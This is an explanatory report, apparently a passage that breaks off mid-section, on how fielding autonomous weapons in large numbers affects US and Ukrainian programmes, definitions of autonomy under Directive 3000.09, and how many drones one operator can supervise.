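# How the scale of deployment changes command, testing and accountability for autonomous weapons

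## What autonomous weapons are and how many are being fielded

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. For decades navies have mounted autonomous guns that, once a crew switches them on, detect and shoot at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The 2020s have brought a change in scale. American officials have gone from planning for a few thousand cheap uncrewed machines to talking about millions, and Ukraine already builds drones by the million, although people still pilot most of them.

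Large numbers of autonomous weapons raise problems that a single weapon does not. One person can hardly watch a hundred drones, and a software fault shared by every machine of one type could cause hundreds of accidents on the same day. Most of the public evidence on these problems comes from American documents and the war in Ukraine. The machines differ a good deal between these two sources, so it matters which of them count as autonomous.

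### Piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own target. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the camera feed, steers the aircraft, picks the target and carries out the strike. The small "first-person-view" drones that both armies fly in Ukraine mostly work this way, over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable.

Jamming can cut the radio link, often in the last stretch of the flight, and manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks the drone's software onto it. The software then tracks the vehicle's image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The drone guides itself for the last seconds, but it is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or kinds of target, that a person has selected. This classification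 doesn't depend on how far the drone flies by itself. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities can fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot, but usually to coordinates that somebody entered before launch.

An autonomous weapon also selects its target. A crew might send a drone into an area to look for tanks. The software searches the area, classifies what the sensors detect, and attacks an object it labels a tank, without anyone looking at that object before the strike. Because a person still chose tanks as the kind of target, human and machine selection overlap, and specialists dispute where the boundary lies.

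Officials use the word "autonomous" much more loosely. In Pentagon speeches and budget requests, "autonomous systems" can include mine detectors, uncrewed boats and ordinary drones as well as weapons that find their own targets. Most published totals therefore count uncrewed machines, and the share that are autonomous weapons is unknown.

### The case for mass

One argument for fielding drones in large numbers is that they cost far less than what they can destroy. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the Pentagon's main drone development group, told an industry conference in 2026 that an adversary can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship, and that the United States is losing that exchange, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*. The ship costs 20,000 times as much as the drone, but a successful attack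 costs more than one drone because defenders jam or shoot down many for each one that hits. Even so, a thousand lost drones would cost only a twentieth as much as the ship. Weapons bought for this use have to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing them.

Ukrainian officials put more weight on soldiers' lives. Yevhen Khmara, the defence minister, says drones make units more effective and lower the risk to troops (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). His predecessor, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants robots to eventually replace the infantry (Military Times, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, 2026). Ukraine is fighting a larger country, and it can replace machines faster than people.

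The American case for fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers is mostly about China. In an August 2023 speech, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said China's biggest military advantage was mass: more ships, more missiles and more people. She proposed to counter it with large numbers of American machines that Chinese planners would find harder to anticipate and harder to hit. In *Move Fast and Scale*, their 2026 history of the effort, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, add that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, and that American industry was not ready to build attritable machines in quantity. Hicks and Sherman also deny that she ever thought cheap mass would be enough to defeat China.

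None of this strictly requires autonomy, since a country could in principle build a million piloted drones. But a force that needs a trained pilot and a working radio link for every drone will run short of both, and the obvious way to keep adding drones is to have software take over some of the pilot's work.

### Replicator

Hicks announced the Replicator Initiative in the same speech, on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field attritable autonomous systems in "multiple thousands in multiple domains" (air, sea, land and so on) within 18 to 24 months.

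Under Replicator, senior officials chose machines that the armed services were already developing, found money for them and removed bureaucratic obstacles, without creating a new office. Approvals that normally follow one another over one to two years ran in parallel and took about three months. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Hicks approved a first group of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in the spring of 2024. The second group, which she approved that summer, put more emphasis on communications and on software that lets different machines work together. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. The budget was about $1 billion over two years.

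The machines' autonomy is harder to establish because the Pentagon named only some of them. The first it identified, the Switchblade 600, is a small missile-like drone whose operator picks the target on a video screen. Even a complete count of Replicator deliveries would therefore not show how many autonomous weapons were delivered.

By December 2023 lawmakers and industry figures were already calling the plan disorganised and confusing, Politico reported. One executive dismissed it as public relations because the Pentagon had given no budget. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican who supported faster innovation, warned against funding drones with money meant for long-range anti-ship missiles. Some officials resented that Hicks had kept the plan from most of the Pentagon until she announced it. By early 2025 others were complaining that it had been too small.

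Hicks and Sherman answer most of these criticisms. They say they published the goal to deter Beijing and rouse industry, and withheld the details so that Chinese intelligence could not use them. Money came slowly, they say, because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They write that taking money from missile accounts was never considered. They also insist that Replicator was meant not only to buy drones but also to prove that the department could take a weapon from prototype to volume production quickly, and to give others a method they could repeat. A second round, Replicator 2, applied the method to defences against small drones. They concede that publishing a cost figure earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

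It is unclear whether the thousands of systems arrived on time. In August 2025 a former officer of the Defense Innovation Unit said that "hundreds" had reached troops by the time he left in June, with thousands more on contract. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had moved to a new group under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. Hicks and Sherman say the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025. They say they do not know whether it met its deadline, but they think it may have reached the goal since. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary who inherited the programme, told Congress in 2025 that it had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. His praise carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter the previous administration, but he did not give a count.

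*Move Fast and Scale* is good evidence of what the founders intended and how they got around their own bureaucracy, but much weaker evidence of results. Its writers have a reputation at stake, and the secrecy they defend prevents outsiders from checking.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and its budget

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator, received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass certain budget measures. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that the Pentagon has more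 freedom over when to spend reconciliation money, and that such money suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

Much of the request is for things other than drones. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion, though it lists the sum under a different programme, Drone Dominance. Purchases of uncrewed systems take $16.9 billion, a little under a third. Defences against drones take $14.4 billion, and logistics in contested areas $13.5 billion. Another $4.5 billion is for collaborative autonomy, the technology behind swarms (groups of machines that coordinate their actions). The remaining $4.3 billion is for institutional systems and personnel.

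Hegseth said in October 2026 that the money would take the department from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions. Drone Dominance, which began in December 2025, is already meant to acquire about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or about $3,000 each. Replicator had a similar budget for a few thousand machines and their software. The average prices therefore differ by roughly a hundredfold, and a combined count of the two kinds is a poor measure of military strength.

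Congress has been unreceptive to funding DAWG through reconciliation. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, including DAWG's share. The House then passed a budget resolution that allowed $60 billion, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reported in October.

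Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee offered somewhat more. Their bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. It is unclear whether that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request. Either way, the two committees' amounts range from about 2 to 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for.

The senators object more to one-time funding than to the drones themselves. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that manufacturers invest in new production when they see steady yearly orders, and that a single infusion of cash doesn't give them that assurance. They add that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. A force that expects to lose its drones, as with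 attritable weapons, has to keep buying them. A one-time purchase would leave it with a stock that shrinks with use and ages in storage.

By November the reconciliation route seemed closed. Chris Coons, the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for it, according to Defense Daily's *Coons*. None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and a stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader took a first procedural step towards a package combining another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill, though much of the military funding remained in dispute. Stopgap laws largely freeze spending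 at the previous year's level, so DAWG is presumably still spending at near its 2026 rate.

Marks has warned that the group will lose momentum if it gets no money, and he seemed especially worried about the lack of standardisation. He said he had visited a Special Forces unit training with six to eight different drone systems, each requiring different skills, and that the force needed to settle on one or two. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the department may give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap ones.

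### Autonomous Warfare Command

In June 2026, senators proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in their version of the defence policy bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. On 30 September Hegseth announced a command of his own, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Combatant commands ordinarily direct forces from all the services, either in a region or for a function such as transport. The new one would also have powers that normally belong to a service, including the power to buy its own equipment. Hegseth attributed Ukraine's success to a system built for rapid adaptation more than to any one type of drone, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants the people who buy the machines and the people who fight with them in the same organisation. He also argues that spending on this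 scale needs a central structure to direct it.

Under a memo of 30 November, officials are to discuss the necessary legal powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He may need to do so. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the defence policy bill looked tenuous in early December.

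Some outside experts doubt the design. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, thinks a development agency that hands finished systems to the services would work better. He considers it a very bad idea for a distant headquarters to run drone operations, because units in combat have to coordinate drones closely with everything else they are doing. John Ferrari, a retired major general, said nobody involved yet knows how to build such a command, but he did not seem to blame them, since they have set a direction and a commander will have to work out the rest.

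### Ukraine, Russia and China

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At 10 million a year, Ukrainian factories would fill Drone Dominance's entire two-year order in less than a fortnight. The defence ministry's purchasing agency reported in October that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Former defence minister Fedorov attributes more than 95 per cent of strikes to drones and counts over 700 manufacturers (Censor.NET, *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*). These claims all come from a government at war or a recent member of it, so they are probably better as a guide to scale than as exact counts.

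Most of the machines are small and short-ranged. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Over a year, the current rate would produce roughly 1 per cent of the annual total Zelensky gave.

None of these figures separates piloted drones from autonomous ones, but the autonomous share appears to be small. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, and Military Times reports that a human operator almost always controls them, usually over the Starlink satellite network. The evidence for aerial drones is less direct. Fedorov says his new venture plans to develop AI strike drones, and Britain and Ukraine have signed a data-sharing deal to help develop AI drone swarms, which suggests that neither is yet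 routine. Even 1 per cent of 10 million, however, would be 100,000 weapons. Ukraine's experience so far is a better guide to how a country builds, supplies and loses drones in bulk than to how people supervise machines that choose their own targets.

Figures for Russia are less precise. Hicks and Sherman write that Iran, Ukraine and Russia have routinely produced tens of thousands of attritable systems a month. That is far below Zelensky's claim, which works out at more than 800,000 a month for Ukraine alone, so they may have larger machines in mind. Fedorov worries less about Russia's current output than about how quickly its larger industry can copy and mass-produce a new weapon.

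Hicks and Sherman describe DJI's hold on the small-drone market and the rapid modernisation of the Chinese military, but they say little about the autonomous weapons China has in service and do not give a number. The numerical advantage that Replicator was supposed to offset was in ships, missiles and people. Judging by its factories, China could very likely build autonomous weapons in huge quantities.

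### Twenty prototypes and ten thousand weapons

At Drone Dominance's average price, 10,000 drones would cost about $30 million, a small sum for the Pentagon. The harder changes come after the purchase. The table compares a typical trial with a fleet, meaning all the fielded weapons of one type or under one command. Both sizes are illustrative, and the entries describe a general pattern rather than any particular programme.

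| | Trial of 20 prototypes | Fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates them | The maker's engineers and a few picked operators | Ordinary troops in many units, with standard training and regular turnover |
| Who maintains them | The people who built them, with spare parts at hand | Unit technicians and depots, with contractors for difficult faults; troops throw away and replace many of the cheapest |
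| Where they are used | One or two test ranges, in weather and radio conditions that the testers know | Several regions at once, under jamming, against an enemy who adapts |
| How often the software changes | Whenever the engineers want, sometimes between flights, on all 20 together | In releases that reach units at different times, so that several versions are in service at once |

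## Frameworks for describing autonomy on the battlefield

Several frameworks describe how much a weapon does by itself, each designed for a different purpose. Engineers use numbered scales to divide work between a person and a computer. Officials and journalists talk about a human "in the loop". The Pentagon sorts weapons into categories, mainly to decide which ones need senior officials' approval. Most of these frameworks are older than the plans to field weapons by the hundred thousand, and it isn't clear that they still work when one person is in charge of a hundred machines.

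### Numbered levels of automation

The oldest framework still in common use comes from undersea robotics. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer share a decision. In its best-known form, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without involving the person.

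A single number for autonomy doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone that finds vehicles without help but needs a person to decide which of them to attack would score high on the first two and low on the third.

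The Pentagon went on to fund many studies of "levels of autonomy", and the armed services turned the levels into development plans. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, recommended abandoning the levels. It argued that Sheridan had meant them to describe what a person and a machine are doing at a given moment in a mission. According to the board, developers had wrongly assumed that a vehicle stays at one level throughout a mission and that each level is harder to reach than the last. They had focused on the computer and neglected the people working with it, so the services had to add staff to make up for what the designs had left out.

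This criticism applies only partly to the 2000 model, which allows different functions to have different levels of autonomy. Scales also remained in use. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (2020), by a Lockheed Martin team, rated a machine's independence from level 1 (manual) to level 10 (full autonomy), on a scale with a different origin from Sheridan's. The team also examined ten American government organisations and found that each had its own definition of autonomy, and that the definitions changed from year to year.

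### A human in, on or out of the loop

Outside engineering, most people describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09 in 2012, gives these definitions in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks.

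Frameworks that classify weapons by the human's relation to the loop suit some weapons well. The Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself, works under an operator's supervision, so the human is on the loop.

Guided missiles are harder to classify. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, described an example to Schneider. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches a missile. Partway through the flight, it switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. By Scharre's definition, the human is out of the loop once the missile is launched. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies "fire and forget" weapons like this one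 as having a human in the loop, because a person identified the target beforehand.

American targeting doctrine adds another meaning of "human in the loop". The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. If software proposes a target and then waits for a person's approval, the human is in the loop by Scharre's definition, but the software has arguably initiated the action. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which could mean at least three things. Heather Roff, a researcher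 on autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that the phrase may be making it harder to think about what is wrong with such systems.

### Three independent dimensions

In War on the Rocks, Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three different things, and the loop describes only the first, the relationship between the machine and its human controller. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a trip wire, through a self-driving car that follows rules, to a robot that learns behaviour nobody could have predicted from its code. The third is the task the machine performs. A mine and a toaster both rely on simple switches and work without supervision once somebody has set them, so they differ only in their task.

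Scharre considers "full autonomy" meaningless until someone names the task, because a machine can rank high on one dimension of autonomy and low on another. He would rather know which tasks a person does and which a machine does.

Distinguishing a machine's complexity from its operator's role is most useful for working out why two parties disagree about autonomy. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction", according to Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. Hardly any weapon meets that standard, which is based on complexity. The American definitions depend on what the operator does, however simple or sophisticated the machine. A government using the British standard could therefore truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while fielding some that the United States would call autonomous.

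The dimensions don't settle any of these disagreements, though. Scharre concedes that no clear boundary separates "automatic" from "automated" or "automated" from "autonomous", and he proposes no threshold that a regulator could apply.

### Echelons, timelines and trade-offs

The Defense Science Board proposed a framework as a starting point for designers to use instead of levels of autonomy. It describes a system from three perspectives.

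The board began with echelons, the layers of command. A vehicle operator steers, works the sensors and monitors the vehicle's condition. A team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the wider situation and decides what to do when plans fail. Software can take over work at any of these layers, and the board complained that developers had mostly automated the lowest one.

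The board also looked at how the right division of labour between person and computer changes during a single mission. A computer might plan the route and handle the take-off, hand decisions to a person when something unexpected happens, and take over again for the landing.

Finally, it listed five trade-offs in which more autonomy can improve one thing and damage another:

| Trade-off | What a designer can gain | What can go wrong |
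|---|---|---|
| Best performance against resilience | Precise results in situations the designers understood | Brittleness when something new happens |
| Efficiency against thoroughness | Less computation | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Central against distributed control | Decisions at the right layer of command | High cost of coordination |
| Local against global view | A choice between close detail and a wide area | Too much data and slower decisions |
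| Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, and risks matched to priorities | Cooperation breaks down |

America's remotely piloted aircraft illustrate the board's point. The military originally planned for 20 orbits, or places over which it would keep an aircraft in the air. Commanders came to demand 85, around the clock and with more ambitious surveillance, which exceeded what the system's designers had allowed for. The board found that a single orbit often took 170 people to support. At that rate, 85 orbits would require more than 14,000 people. Rating autonomy from one to ten would not capture any of this, because each aircraft was as autonomous as before.

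The framework has a drawback for anyone outside engineering. It produces a list of risks to consider but does not put the weapon in a category, so a lawyer could not use it to decide whether a rule applies to that weapon.

### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive in force when this year's argument over definitions began, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which can start an attack without a person's permission but let that person stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

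A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Missiles that find their target after launch also qualify if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will see only the targets they selected. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on both its design and how troops use it.

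Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and it excludes general classes of target and even specific models of tank. Many people call a weapon semi-autonomous when a person has chosen only the kind of target. The directive is stricter, and classes a drone that attacks any tank it finds in an area as autonomous.

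The Pentagon requires weapons in every category to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They do not have to steer it or approve each shot. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that no fixed level of judgment could suit every weapon and every kind of war. This is reasonable enough, since there is no time for discussion when a gun is defending a ship from missiles. But the wording also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

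Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but it is hardly more precise. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate and suggests "mindful" instead, which seems no easier to check.

### The 2026 dispute over definitions

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including one that would curtail human judgment. Other writers responded to the order by arguing about the definitions.

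Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, propose the largest change to how autonomy is described. Their paper *Defining Autonomy* divides it between two layers, the platform, such as a drone that navigates and recognises targets without a radio link, and the coordinating software, which combines sensor data, assigns tasks and tracks hundreds or thousands of machines. They think people still picture an autonomous weapon as a flying machine, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether part of a munition or software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

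Bondar and Mande have identified a gap in the directive. Suppose a program picks out vehicles in satellite images and sends their coordinates to a drone. An inspector who examined only the drone would find an ordinary guided weapon that flies to a given point. The program selected the targets, but the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A lawyer might reply that the drone and the program together make up one weapon system, which the definition already covers. Bondar and Mande would presumably answer that the directive should say so plainly.

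Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, make the best objection in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They separate the decision to start a military operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Software that recommends targets belongs to the middle stage, and they write that it is not a weapon system. People decide whether to accept its recommendations and pass them to whoever operates the weapon.

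Horowitz and Kahn's objection defeats the broadest version of the CSIS proposal, in which Bondar and Mande say their definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include a great deal of software that only advises people, and perhaps some that only plans ammunition deliveries. The objection doesn't apply to the definition itself, which is narrower because it requires the software to be able to select and engage targets on its own. The two sides may disagree less about today's software than about tomorrow's. Bondar and Mande's main wartime example, Ukraine's Delta system, coordinates drones that mostly have pilots, and in the typical strike they describe, a commander still decides to attack. Their case is a forecast that software will soon do this without a person.

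Their paper also shows how imprecise the vocabulary is. It states in one place that nobody has fielded a drone that is completely autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes keeping the categories but clarifying them. Tan argues that Congress and the public cannot oversee these weapons if people mean different things by the terms. He accepts that some vagueness is intentional. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. But he thinks the Pentagon should at least explain how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group.

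In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive excludes general classes of target, such as "any armoured vehicle", but it doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm may do so, software is deciding which tanks were in the group, and it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for a mistake.

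The strongest objection to Tan is that even with better examples, the definitions would still apply to individual weapons, while the important choices move elsewhere. He partly concedes this, since he expects individual weapons to become parts of a connected mesh and wants the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out operations would fit. An update that addressed both would start to resemble an overhaul. CSIS once held a position closer to Tan's. Its *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, found no need for a broad rewrite.

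Horowitz and Kahn doubt that any sharper line will work, because they see autonomy as a matter of degree. They think the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in choosing and attacking targets. They are probably right about the technology, but an official who has to decide which weapons need special approval must still draw a line somewhere. International negotiators have also struggled to draw one. A UN expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but as Horowitz and Kahn point out, its members agreed only on how to characterise these weapons and have yet to define them.

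### Five hundred drones and five

An example shows how these frameworks treat the number of weapons. Suppose 500 armed drones search an area for military vehicles. Their software identifies possible targets and sends pictures of them to five operators, and no drone attacks until an operator approves. Now suppose there are only five drones, one for each operator, and nothing else changes.

If every drone proposes a target once every ten minutes, the large group produces 50 proposals a minute. Each operator receives ten a minute, which leaves six seconds for each proposal. With five drones, each operator receives one proposal every ten minutes. The figures are invented, but the hundredfold difference depends only on the numbers of drones and operators.

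| Framework | 500 drones, five operators | Five drones, five operators |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered levels | Level 5 for the decision to attack; higher for searching and analysis | The same |
| The loop | In the loop for attacks | The same |
| Three dimensions | A person approves attacks; software of moderate complexity searches and identifies | The same for each drone |
| Echelons, timelines and trade-offs | Operators do a team leader's job, with a high risk of data overload | Operators do a vehicle operator's job and can coordinate by talking |
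| Directive's categories | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Doubtful at six seconds a target | Probably satisfied |
| Platform and coordinating software | Software has to divide the area and share out the proposals | Operators can do this themselves |

The numbered levels, the loop and the directive's categories classify both groups the same way. The classification would change only if somebody altered the design, however overloaded the operators were. For example, an overworked unit might ask for a timer, so that a drone attacks unless an operator objects within ten seconds. The timer would move the drones from level 5 to level 6, put the operators on the loop instead of in it, and turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

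Operators could also save time by approving targets in groups. One click might cover the twelve trucks of a particular convoy, and the drones would remain semi-autonomous. Tan's problem would then arise more often, because more approved groups would scatter before the drones reached them.

Scharre's dimensions describe each drone the same way whether it belongs to a group of five or 500. Applied to the whole group, they also cover tasks such as dividing the search area, which people could do for five drones but software must do for 500. However, the framework does not require an analyst to treat the group as the machine. The Defense Science Board's framework accounts for the difference in scale directly because it includes the people, their workload and the effort of coordinating them.

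Bondar and Mande's division also gives a different answer, though the legal status is the same. Five people can coordinate five drones by talking, but 500 drones need software to coordinate them. As long as operators approve every target, that software is not an autonomous weapon, even under the proposed definition. If the software approved targets itself, it would become one, and a single program would choose targets for all 500 drones.

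Most frameworks leave out the number of machines, perhaps because their designers had one machine and one operator in mind. This explanation fits the numbered levels and the loop, and the Lockheed Martin team's experience also supports it. The team could not find a framework in the literature for teams of crewed and uncrewed machines, so it had to build one. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* adds a dimension for collaboration, with separate ratings for how machines work with one another and with people. It distinguishes machines that only avoid conflicts from a swarm, in which the group makes the decisions and individual machines have no plans of their own. But this dimension measures cooperation, not quantity. Five drones can form a swarm, while 10,000 drones that ignore one another would rate no higher for working together than a single drone, even though they could overwhelm the people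 in charge of them.

The explanation fits the directive less well. The text covers networked defences and attacks by many weapons at once, so it was plainly written with more than one machine in mind. Its categories leave out the number of weapons because they depend on who selects the target, which can stay the same at any scale. The requirement for "appropriate" judgment gives a reviewer grounds to object that five people cannot exercise it over 500 drones. But the directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator and no minimum time for a decision, so another reviewer could approve the same arrangement.

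## How many weapons one person can supervise

CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small first-person-view drone currently takes three to six people. These include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Even at three people each, 500 simultaneous strikes would require 1,500 people.

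Because these drones are remotely piloted, much of the work is flying and watching, which software can increasingly do. Armed forces hope to reverse the ratio and have one person supervise dozens or hundreds of weapons. The number one person can supervise depends on how often each weapon needs a person, and for how long.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to sort it out. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.)

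A robot's full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and it occupies the operator only for the interaction time. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's day:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention, it takes up a seventh of the operator's time, so one person can manage seven drones (the fan-out). A piloted drone has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

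The formula is optimistic, partly because it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out first which robot needs help, and then what it was doing and what has gone wrong. They thought the second step was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If each extra drone adds one second to every interaction, the operator in the example can manage five drones instead of seven. Doubling the neglect time to two minutes then raises the number only to eight, while the simple formula predicts 13.

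The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it describes an operator who moves from one robot to the next and ignores false alarms. In combat, several robots will often need help at once. If a jammer cuts off satellite navigation for all seven drones, the last one waits a full minute for attention. Swarms add another difficulty, since one machine's problem can quickly spread to its neighbours. Crandall and Cummings (2007) developed measures of operator capacity on the assumption that each robot has an independent task.

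Operators who don't trust a robot check on it sooner than they need to, which shortens its neglect time in practice. A designer can lengthen neglect time in unhelpful ways, for instance by making the robot slower, so that it takes longer to get into trouble but achieves less.

### The time needed to approve targets

An armed drone may fly for an hour without help and still need a person's permission to attack. Suppose 500 weapons each propose two targets an hour, a person takes 30 seconds to review each proposal, and commanders replace the weapons they lose. These figures are illustrative, and the rate of proposals is a third of that in the earlier example of 500 drones.

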